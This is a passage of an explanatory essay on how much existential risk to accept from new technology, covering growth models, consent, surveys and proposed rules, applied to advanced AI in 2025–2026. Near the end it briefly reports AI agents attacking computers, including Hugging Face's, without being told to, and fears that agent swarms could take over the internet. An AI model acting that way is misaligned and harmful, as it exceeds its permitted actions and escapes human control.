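The newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster development increases both consumption and safety. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, quotes this version's qualification that the safest growth rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

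Suppose humanity faces a dangerous period that would last a century at today's speed of development, with a state hazard of 0.2 percent a year, and is safe afterward. Suppose also that the experiments needed to get through it carry a total risk of either 5 or 55 percent at today's speed, and that their contribution to cumulative risk rises in proportion to speed. If v is speed relative to today's, cumulative risk is 0.2/v + 0.05v in the milder case and 0.2/v + 0.8v in the worse one. The table gives the chance of survival.

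| Speed compared with today | Experiments carry 5 percent risk | Experiments carry 55 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 44% | 37% |
| Half | 65% | 45% |
| The same | 78% | 37% |
| Double | 82% | 18% |
| Four times | 78% | 4% |

The safest speed is twice today's in one case and half today's in the other. Both speeds are positive, so the finding that some growth is safer than none does not show that the world should grow faster than it does now. In this example, people should speed up if today's state risk exceeds the transition risk and slow down if it is lower. In Bostrom's launch models, the danger from superintelligence is transition risk, while someone who worries mainly about nuclear war would count much of the danger as state risk.

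### Rivalry and bad policy

The Kuznets curve also assumes that somebody chooses the best safety policy for the whole of civilisation, which governments plainly do not do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that the response to existential risk falls far short of what would be best even for a government that discounts the future at an ordinary rate.

If policymakers counted only a twentieth of what a catastrophe would destroy, then with the simulation's values they would start giving up consumption for safety about a century late, when the hazard had already passed 1 percent a year. Total risk would be far higher than necessary. But growth would still make them act sooner, so passing through the dangerous levels quickly would still help.

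In the discussion that followed *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), Shulman raised a more fundamental objection to the model, arguing that rivalry drives dangerous spending at any level of wealth. If two hostile states each spend a fixed share of income on weapons, their weapons budgets double when their incomes do. Each may want safety more than before but still fear falling behind. If that pattern lasts, the hazard need not fall as people get richer, and growth could bring catastrophe sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a policy failure could reverse their conclusion if it is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the extra safety that wealth buys.

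Whether rivalry is that severe is a political question that cannot be settled with their model. Rich democracies have mostly stopped fighting one another, but the United States and the Soviet Union built most of their nuclear weapons while both were growing richer. Even if wealth makes the leading powers want to live, that is not enough reason to expect them to cooperate.

Some advocates of growth draw much stronger conclusions from the result than Trammell and Aschenbrenner do. The newsletter Faster, please!, in *AI acceleration*, concludes from the 2024 draft that "slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all". 2PM tells business leaders that when danger already exists, pausing only prolongs exposure to it. Yet the draft deals with speeding up technology as a whole, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model,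 regulation is one of the main ways growth makes people safer. They recommend measures against existential risk that are well targeted and do little to slow general progress. A pause on the most dangerous AI research is targeted, but people who expect AI to speed up every other field will think it slows general progress a great deal.

### Bringing the end forward too

Ord doubts that keeping every later generation a little further ahead would make faster progress worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe stayed the same. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he draws the value of human life at each moment as a curve, and the area under it is the value of the future. In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) examines the far end of that curve.

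Suppose life improves steadily from 1 unit of value a year to 100 over the next thousand years, and then humanity ends. Now suppose all progress happens one year sooner. If an asteroid causes the end, it still arrives on the same date, so people skip a year worth 1 unit and gain another worth 100, which makes the future better by 99 units. But if the cause is a technology that leads to extinction soon after its discovery, an example in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, the end also comes a year sooner. People skip the year worth 1 unit and gain nothing, so the future is slightly worse.

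On these figures, advancing progress is still a good bet if there is more than a 1 percent chance that the end date is fixed. The larger uncertainty is whether the advance makes extinction more or less likely. The whole future in this example is worth about 50,500 units, so an added extinction risk of 0.2 percent now would cancel the gain of 99 units, and an equal reduction in risk would double it. Ord concludes that the general case for advancing progress is weak because people know so little about how progress affects the end of humanity. He suggests learning more about that connection or changing which kinds of progress come first.

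Discounting the future hides the problem. At 2 percent a year, what happens in a thousand years hardly counts, so the advance in this example is worth about 5 units whether or not humanity's end also comes sooner. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* grants that Ord's argument is powerful if the future isn't discounted, though its author favours progress.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument can avoid the difficulty where the danger is state risk. Getting through a century of nuclear standoffs faster lowers the total chance that humanity goes extinct during it, which is worth far more than reaching each later stage a year sooner. But the ten experiments carry an 18 percent chance of extinction at any speed, so running them faster only brings forward the rewards and the possible extinction.

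## Who may accept the risk, and how much do people say they would accept?

Bostrom compared launching a superintelligence to heart surgery that might save or kill the patient. But even a surgeon who is sure that an operation would lengthen a patient's life needs the patient's permission. Nobody can get permission from eight billion people, and many of them will not hear of the decision until after someone makes it. A gamble can therefore improve everyone's prospects and still wrong the people forced to take part.

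### When may people endanger others?

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to judging risks only by their probabilities and outcomes. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The one available repairman could stop it, but he would have a 90 percent chance of dying. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released. Hansson still thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him in, because it would be unfair to him. If the repairman volunteered, much of the unfairness would disappear, although the probabilities would stay the same.

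Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to have their health or property endangered by others, but that this right can sometimes be overridden. He considers several rules for when it can. It isn't enough that somebody gains more than the endangered person loses, because a factory could then poison its neighbours to benefit distant customers. Requiring every risk to benefit the person who bears it is too strict, because it would rule out a stranger's driving, which endangers a pedestrian without benefiting her.

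Drivers can solve this by granting one another the same permission. Most exchanges of risk are less direct. For example, a woman may live beside a factory whose products she never uses and buy from another that pollutes someone else's town. Hansson therefore asks whether the whole system of risk-taking works to each person's advantage. He adds that the system must be equitable, because otherwise an upper class could leave all the dangerous work to people who were barely better off than they would be outside society.

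Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, similarly argue that because a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger from a superintelligence, fairness requires that she also share the benefits if things go well. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends sorting people by whether they bear the risk, benefit from it or decide about it. The founder of an AI company does all three, while the girl may bear the risk without benefiting from it or having a say in it.

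Bostrom and his co-authors also suggest compensating people for the risk itself, especially where nobody could compensate the victims later. Extinction is the clearest case. At the American figure of $10 million per statistical life, compensating eight billion people for a 1 percent risk would cost $800 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. Using lower figures for poor countries would reduce the total, but only by assigning a lower value to the lives of people there. Bostrom and his co-authors warn that the principle could discourage useful experiments if innovators had to pay for the dangers they create but couldn't collect for all the benefits.

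Which risks Hansson's rule permits depends heavily on what counts as an advantage. If the measure is average remaining life, even a launch with a 90 percent risk of killing everybody could pass, as it does in Bostrom's now-or-never comparison. The rule suits dangers like traffic, where people face many small risks and most live to enjoy the benefits. Hansson points out that losses on the scale of a nuclear war don't average out over many decisions.

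### Before or after the outcome

Contractualists such as Scanlon compare people's complaints one by one instead of adding them up. With risks, they also have to decide when to make the comparison. Suppose a vaccine would save each of a million children from losing a leg, but would kill one child whom nobody can identify beforehand. On an ex ante view, which Frick defends, each child's complaint depends on her prospects before the vaccination. Saving her leg is worth a one-in-a-million risk of death, so no child has a serious complaint. On an ex post view, complaints depend on how people actually fare. One child will die, which is worse than what any child would suffer without the vaccine, so the ex post view seems to forbid the vaccine even though every parent would want it.

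The ex ante view is harder to accept in other cases. Suppose a government picks one citizen in a million by lottery for a deadly medical experiment that will add a year to everyone else's life. Everyone's prospects improve before the draw, but it is hard to believe that the person dragged to the laboratory has no complaint.

In a gamble with extinction, everyone wins or everyone loses, so there is no single unlucky victim. But refusing to add up people's complaints can make the risk seem far too small. A one-in-10,000 risk of extinction reduces each person's life expectancy by an average of a day and a half, while a dying patient whom the dangerous technology would save would gain 40 years. If only the strongest individual claim counts, and people judge claims ex ante (before the outcome is known), they should run the risk to save the patient, although the expected number of deaths is 800,000.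 A contractualist can answer that a claim against being killed is stronger than a claim to rescue, but here the claim against being killed would have to be 10,000 times as strong.

The same feature weakens the case for reducing risks. Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) argues that, on either view, efforts to prevent catastrophes typically give each person only an extremely weak claim to help. A child who will die of malaria without a bed net has a much stronger claim. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* concludes that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism.

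Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that anyone can avoid adding up harms and benefits across people. She argues that many of the principles contractualists propose are really forms of aggregation, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to ordinary activities that carry some risk to others. If she is right, a workable contractualism must sometimes give weight to the number of people affected, and extinction would affect everyone alive.

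### Nobody has agreed to a ban either

Requiring everyone's actual consent would stop almost everything, because any resident of a town could forbid the others to drive or to heat their houses with coal. The same problem arises with a dangerous technology such as superintelligence. A healthy 20-year-old may never have agreed to its launch, but a ban would also lack the consent of an 85-year-old whom the technology might have saved.

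The 20-year-old seems to have the better complaint. The company that builds the machine puts her in danger, while a ban leaves the old man facing the same ageing he would have faced anyway. Hansson's right covers dangers that other people create, so it supports her. The old man can reply that a ban would also stop people who were willing to help him, as if the police held back a lifeguard. But if the rescue might kill people who never agreed to it, stopping it also protects them. That gives objectors a stronger claim than people who lose a chance of benefit. It probably doesn't give each objector a veto however small the risk and however many people would die without the technology.

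Some philosophers appeal instead to what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains, John Harsanyi thought they would choose the society with the highest expected wellbeing, treating each position in it as equally likely to be theirs. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. Under Harsanyi's method, Bostrom's figures could justify the launch. Under Rawls's, the answer depends on whether dying in a catastrophe is worse than the worst life under a ban. Much of the dispute is about how to choose under uncertainty, so hypothetical consent can't settle it until people agree on that.

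### People who do not exist yet

Future people can't consent to launching a risky technology or to banning it, because they don't exist when somebody has to choose. Waiting to ask them doesn't help, because different people would be born after a launch than after a ban. People alive after a successful gamble would owe their existence to it, and most would probably be glad that somebody took it. A failed gamble would leave nobody to ask. Surviving descendants would therefore approve about as much whether the original risk was 1 percent or 90 percent.

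A trustee could speak for future people, but would first have to decide whom to represent. Finneron-Burns holds that nobody has a claim to be born, so on her view the trustee should protect only those who will live, for instance from inheriting a tyranny. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge what she and Frick assume about merely possible people. If possible people have some claim to exist, the trustee should object to extinction on their behalf too. The trustee might also object to permanently banning a technology if it would have been safe and allowed many more of them to live.

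### Do people find extinction uniquely bad?

The wishes of people alive today are easier to discover. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's comparison to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Participants who chose the difference between the second and third found extinction uniquely bad.

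The researchers gave different groups different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants that humanity could recover from the lesser catastrophe and have a long future. In a fourth, they told participants that this future would be better than today in every conceivable way. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

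| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally think of the immediate victims and overlook what would have come later. The zebra results and the British infertility results support this, but the American increase in the infertility version was small enough to be due to chance. The last row shows that most people agree with Parfit once they accept a very hopeful forecast, but not that they believe the forecast. People in a separate American sample expected the future to be only about as good as the present. The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including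 a third of the Oxford students who got the plain question.

The main British finding also appeared in the American and Oxford samples, but the same team ran all three studies, and no independent group seems to have repeated the three-outcome question. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) supports the simpler finding that most people think extinction would be bad. In its American and Chinese samples, 66 to 70 percent said this of extinction within a century, compared with 78 percent of Americans in 2019. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since the newer question also offered "neither good nor bad" as an answer.

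Coleman and his co-authors asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 percent among 185 Americans and 40 percent among 143 Chinese participants. The Americans' median estimate of the actual risk was 5 percent, and the Chinese participants' was 15 percent. The thresholds show when people would put prevention first, not how much risk they would accept in exchange for benefits. Someone who puts healthcare ahead of preventing extinction when the risk is 10 percent may still refuse to add another percentage point for any reward.

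The answers are also hard to reconcile. In the same American sample, 63 percent agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, yet 71 percent set a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, so at least a third must have done both. When another American group ranked eight social aims, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Coleman and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,000 people, first asking half of them about a threat to a city of a million. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent but hardly changed how people wanted to divide limited resources.

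People were more generous when they named a budget. The median American in the first sample wanted the world to spend 11 percent of its income on reducing extinction risk and thought it was spending 2 percent. Eleven percent is within the range of optimal spending on AI risk alone in Jones's models.

### What pace do people want for AI?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. About half of them gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. Other participants gave a probability that such an outcome would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 percent. The second question covers only some of the cases included in the first, so its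 outcome can't be more likely. Either the wording affected the answers or the groups happened to differ.

The researchers also said which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. Researchers who believe the danger is substantial evidently don't all want to slow down, perhaps because some expect large benefits and others doubt that a delay would make AI safer.

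Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey because he thought many of its questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Of the some 20,000 researchers invited, only about one in seven took part, which could have biased the results in either direction. Self-selection can matter a lot, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) shows. People who had chosen to attend that event gave a mean of 50.5 percent on a similar question before it began.

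Skill at building AI also doesn't guarantee knowledge of its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central concepts of AI safety.

In a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, 77 percent prioritized designing AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", and 23 percent prioritized pursuing human-level AI directly. But people could choose the first answer whether they would accept a 10 percent risk of extinction or none.

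*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed American voters and AI experts on whether to respond to the risks of advanced AI by accelerating progress, maintaining its current rate, slowing it down or pausing it indefinitely. The voters favoured slower development than the experts did. The question didn't mention what people would lose by slowing down or how much safer they would be, so we can't tell from the answers what they would give up for safety.

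### What could such answers settle?

None of these questions was about what probability of extinction people would accept for a stated benefit. A useful question would describe the danger, the reward and the alternative. One example is whether people would accept a 1 percent chance that everyone dies this year in exchange for a 99 percent chance that everyone gets sixty more healthy years. The question would also need to specify whether a safer version would arrive in twenty years, because the results of the economic models are very different when people can wait. If most people rejected such a question, as Häggström expects, that would suggest that they don't think of humanity's survival as something to trade for other benefits.

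Good answers could correct false claims about what the public wants and replace some of the guesses in Jones's and Bostrom's models, such as how much people value very long lives. They couldn't show how dangerous a technology is. But the public can be rational in tolerating less risk than experts do because, as Hansson observes, people also have to allow for the experts being wrong. Suppose experts put a risk at 0.1 percent, but there is a 5 percent chance that they are wrong and the true risk is 10 percent. The total risk is then about 0.6 percent, six times the experts' figure.

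A majority's willingness to accept a risk also doesn't mean that the minority consents. If 60 percent of the world's people were willing to accept a 1 percent risk of extinction, 3.2 billion others would have to face it against their will, along with children too young to ask. Democracies often override minorities, but the losers can usually try to reverse the decision at the next election. No one could reverse an extinction, whereas voters could later lift a ban on a technology, although that would be too late for anyone who had died waiting for it.

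## What rules for action have been proposed?

Estimates of how much risk to accept differ by factors of thousands, and governments and companies often have to act before anyone can narrow the range. Philosophers, inventors and investors have therefore proposed simpler rules. Most of these rules set a default to follow when nobody can prove anything, and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to depart from it.

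The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce. Suppose a company wants to release a new microbe, and biologists can't tell whether the chance of disaster is one in a hundred or one in a billion. The microbe stays in the laboratory if the company has to show that it is safe, but the company releases it if opponents have to show that it is dangerous.

### Refusing the gamble

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas proposed the strictest rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979; English translation 1984). He thought traditional ethics dealt with neighbours and near consequences, and so had little to offer people whose inventions could end the species. His rule tells them to act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He concluded that nobody may ever stake the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. He allowed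 that people may gamble with their own lives and, within limits, with other people's. A statesman may even risk his country's existence to save it from the worst evils, but not to win it a glorious future, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

Jonas also told decision-makers to give the gloomy forecast more weight than the hopeful one. His default is therefore to refuse unless those who want to go ahead can rule out the catastrophe. Since he wanted to protect humanity's essence as well as its existence, he worried about genetic engineering and drugs that control behaviour. He even doubted that much longer lives would be a benefit, because death makes room for children, who see the world with fresh eyes. The 1,400 more years of life that Bostrom offers would therefore have had little appeal for him.

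Taken literally, the ban gives survival absolute priority, so even the remotest chance of extinction would rule out an action. A defender can answer that Jonas meant serious forecasts, not every imaginable disaster. This makes the rule usable, but only by adding a probability threshold that he didn't supply. The rule also gives no guidance when refusing a technology is dangerous. If an engineered plague might kill everyone and only a risky technology could stop it, humanity is at stake whether the technology is used or refused.

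The precautionary principle resembles Jonas's rule but is milder, and governments have put versions of it into treaties and laws. In the Rio Declaration, governments at a 1992 United Nations conference agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, a group of scientists and activists went further and put the burden of proof on anyone proposing an activity that threatens health or the environment. Under this version, a new technology must wait until its makers have shown that it is safe.

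In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until it is certainly safe protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease, so the principle forbids the delay too. Sunstein thought people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers, such as vivid accidents, and overlook others, such as the lack of a cure.

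He still allowed that when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities, it may be reasonable to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner drew on Rawls to set out three conditions under which this makes sense. People must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum, and the options they reject must have outcomes they could not accept.

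Gardiner's conditions fit some experiments well. A laboratory that refuses to make a deadly virus more contagious gives up a little knowledge, while the worst result of going ahead is a pandemic. The conditions are a worse fit for a technology that might cure ageing. A comfortable 20-year-old may care little about the extra wealth it would bring, but an 85-year-old cares a great deal about living to 90. And if giving up the technology would leave humanity open to other existential risks, the worst outcome of either choice is extinction, so maximin favours neither.

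### Freedom to invent

In 2004, the philosopher Max More wrote the proactionary principle as a direct answer to the precautionary principle. More helped found transhumanism, a movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. His principle makes freedom to innovate the default and puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict it. They must count the benefits a restriction would prevent as fully as the harm it would avert, and they may propose only measures proportionate to the probability and size of that harm. More also put known threats ahead of hypothetical ones. His principle would therefore forbid restrictions based only on public alarm.

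More's rule relies on people's ability to learn from mistakes. In his newsletter Faster, please!, James Pethokoukis quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that anyone who must know how an action will turn out before taking it can never act. Pethokoukis adds that rich, technologically advanced countries have the resources to solve problems as they arise and don't need perfect foresight.

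This argument works well for aeroplanes, which became safe partly because engineers studied crashes. But nobody would be left to study an extinction, and any existential catastrophe remains hypothetical until it happens, so More's preference for proven threats seems to give the largest dangers the lowest priority. He could reply that his rule accounts for the size of the harm, and that even a modest probability of extinction would justify a severe restriction. One clause can fairly be read that way, but the clause about hypothetical threats suggests the opposite, and More gave no formula for reconciling them.

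The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen proposes building as fast as markets allow. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the ideas he calls the enemy. He claims that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder".

Even if AI would end all death on the day it arrived, only about 0.8 percent of people would die during a one-year delay. The delay would save more lives than that if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. And if withholding a cure is murder, it is hard to see why releasing an AI with a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people would be innocent.

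Andreessen thinks the chance is practically zero. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay from earlier in 2023, he called the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that AI is math and code that people own and control, and that it doesn't want anything. Even if AI doesn't want anything, it doesn't follow that people control it. Three years later, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack.

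Some of Andreessen's allies call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc. The movement began on Twitter in 2022, and its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Beff Jezos. He and others describe the growth of intelligence and energy use as a tendency of the universe that people should help along, and some of them would accept machines as humanity's successors. But we can't infer what people should do from what the universe tends to do, just as we can't infer it from natural selection. Many accelerationists also have a better argument that doesn't depend on physics, which is that anyone with the power to hold back technology everywhere would be a danger to everyone else. Caplan's worry about world government gives this argument some support.

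### Choosing between technologies

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy proposed "relinquishment", or permanently giving up certain lines of research while continuing the rest. He worried most about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, because their products might copy themselves and because a small group might be able to misuse them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large factories. Under this rule, someone must first show that a field is too dangerous, and the default is then to stop research in it.

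Joy took hope from the renunciation of biological weapons, which the United States gave up in 1969 and a treaty banned in 1972. However, the Soviet Union signed that treaty and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Defenders of relinquishment can reply that most countries did stay out, and that even a ban some countries break makes a weapon rarer. This reply is reasonable for weapons that take thousands of workers to build, but not where one hidden success could kill everybody. The inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that the knowledge Joy wanted to give up also produces cures, and preferred to relinquish only narrow applications.

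In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom recommended "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, particularly those that protect people from the dangerous ones. He doubted that humanity could permanently give up an important technology without giving up invention altogether, because someone would eventually develop it. But he thought people could change the order in which technologies arrive.

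Suppose that engineered viruses become easy to make in ten years, that good defences against them arrive in 25, and that each year in between carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. The total risk over those 15 years is 14 percent. Bringing the defences forward by ten years cuts it to 5 percent. Delaying the viruses by ten years has the same effect, but it probably also delays medicines based on the same biology. Protective research is therefore the better choice where money can speed it up, and delay is useful mainly where more funding wouldn't bring the defences sooner.

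This approach judges each technology by its effect on total risk, so neither builders nor critics automatically bear the burden of proof. The rule therefore depends on forecasts, and protective technologies are easy to misjudge. A missile shield might tempt its owner to strike first. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make AI safer. The method later helped to make ChatGPT a popular product, which intensified the race to build more powerful systems. Advocates can answer that some cases are much clearer, such as monitoring waste water for new diseases, and that they can start with those without ranking every technology.

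Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to combine Bostrom's idea with Andreessen's enthusiasm. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He would build by default, forbid very little, and give priority to speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as indoor air cleaning, secure software and better ways to check information. Buterin is more suspicious of central authority than Bostrom, and prefers defences that people can use without a central controller.

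Filters and secure software may be useless against a machine far more intelligent than the people who designed them. To address this, Buterin added two safeguards in a January 2025 sequel. The milder one is legal liability for harm that AI causes. If that proved too weak, governments could require AI chips that need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running, so that the world could cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Splitting the permission between several bodies makes abuse harder, but the scheme still creates the kind of central control that defensive acceleration was supposed to avoid.

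| Rule | Default | Who bears the burden of proof | What it would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas's ban | Refuse | Anyone who wants to go ahead | Any gamble with humanity's existence or essence |
| Precautionary principle (strong) | Wait | Makers of the technology | Activities that nobody has shown to be safe |
| Proactionary principle | Go ahead | Anyone who wants a restriction | Restrictions without proportionate evidence |
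| Techno-Optimist Manifesto | Go as fast as possible | Anyone who wants to slow down | Slowing AI down |
| Relinquishment | Stop in the chosen fields | Critics first, then anyone who wants to reopen a field | Whole lines of research |
| Differential technological development | Protection first | Neither side | Nothing for ever, though dangerous technologies wait |
| Defensive acceleration | Build, defence first | Anyone who wants central control | Little, except large-scale computing in an emergency |

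### Advanced AI in 2025 and 2026

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for relinquishment on a larger scale than Joy did. Bostrom summarises their proposal as a global ban, enforced by countries, on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The book suggests that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

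Supporters of a ban this strict don't need Jonas's rule, which gives survival absolute priority. They regard catastrophe as almost certain, and even Bostrom's now-or-never test rules out development when the risk is above 97 percent. Other writers want an indefinite moratorium at a risk of one in ten, which requires putting much more weight on survival, future generations or consent. Häggström, for example, thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

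A ban can drive work into secret programmes, as the Soviet germ laboratories show, and Bostrom lists this as a danger. However, data centres that use as much electricity as a city are harder to hide than laboratories.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for something much weaker in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI automates AI research, its abilities may grow beyond what anyone can understand or control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

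Anyone who sees a fair chance of needing to slow AI research has reason to want a way to do it, so people with very different views of survival and growth could sign the letter. One signer, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than panic, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. More than 1,200 people eventually signed. A count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, found that about 10 percent of employees at Anthropic had signed, along with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its AI company DeepMind. Many senior scientists signed, which is good evidence of worry near the top, but the letter doesn't show what the other employees think.

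Two months later, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had begun to help build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time, but that "an extra year or two" now could greatly reduce the risk.

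Amodei weighs survival against the benefits of AI rather than giving it absolute priority. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he accepts that a delay would let some people die who could have been saved. By the calculation applied to Andreessen's claim, a two-year delay would lead to at most 124 million deaths, and it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1.6 percentage points. Amodei gives no figure, but anyone who expects a delay to greatly reduce a substantial risk must expect a larger reduction than that.

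In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that the risk depends on how people build AI, so it is not a roll of dice with fixed odds. He wants a law that lets the government block dangerous models and makes companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

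These measures fall well short of a year or two. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model from his organisation, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. If companies kept up the 14-day wait throughout, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. The forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that a delay at one stage may achieve little.

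Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. If talks failed, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei seems to think a much shorter delay could make the risks very small. They disagree mainly about how fast safety research can work, and much less about how bad extinction would be.

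On the same day as Amodei's sequel, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which sounds more like Jonas. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and require companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold, which puts the burden of proof on the builders. But they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they don't specify what probability of losing control they would accept, so their promise would still allow a large gamble taken in the belief that it will turn out well.

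President Trump favors continuing AI development by default. In January 2025 he ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to AI innovation, and in September 2026, after Amodei's first essay, he promised that he would "never stifle" the technology, as Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reports. He prefers that companies regulate themselves, and said there is no second place in the race with China. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* adds that he called the companies' warnings a hoax. Because he treats the danger from AI as negligible and the danger of losing to China as real, he could hold this position while valuing survival as much as Amodei does.

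At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" with some bad elements that need careful management. News reports disagree about what he then rejected. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation", a position that would still allow strict American laws. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposed "robust regulation", which would include such laws. Business Standard also reports that his government had just made it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips in other countries, so he is evidently willing to slow AI development by others.

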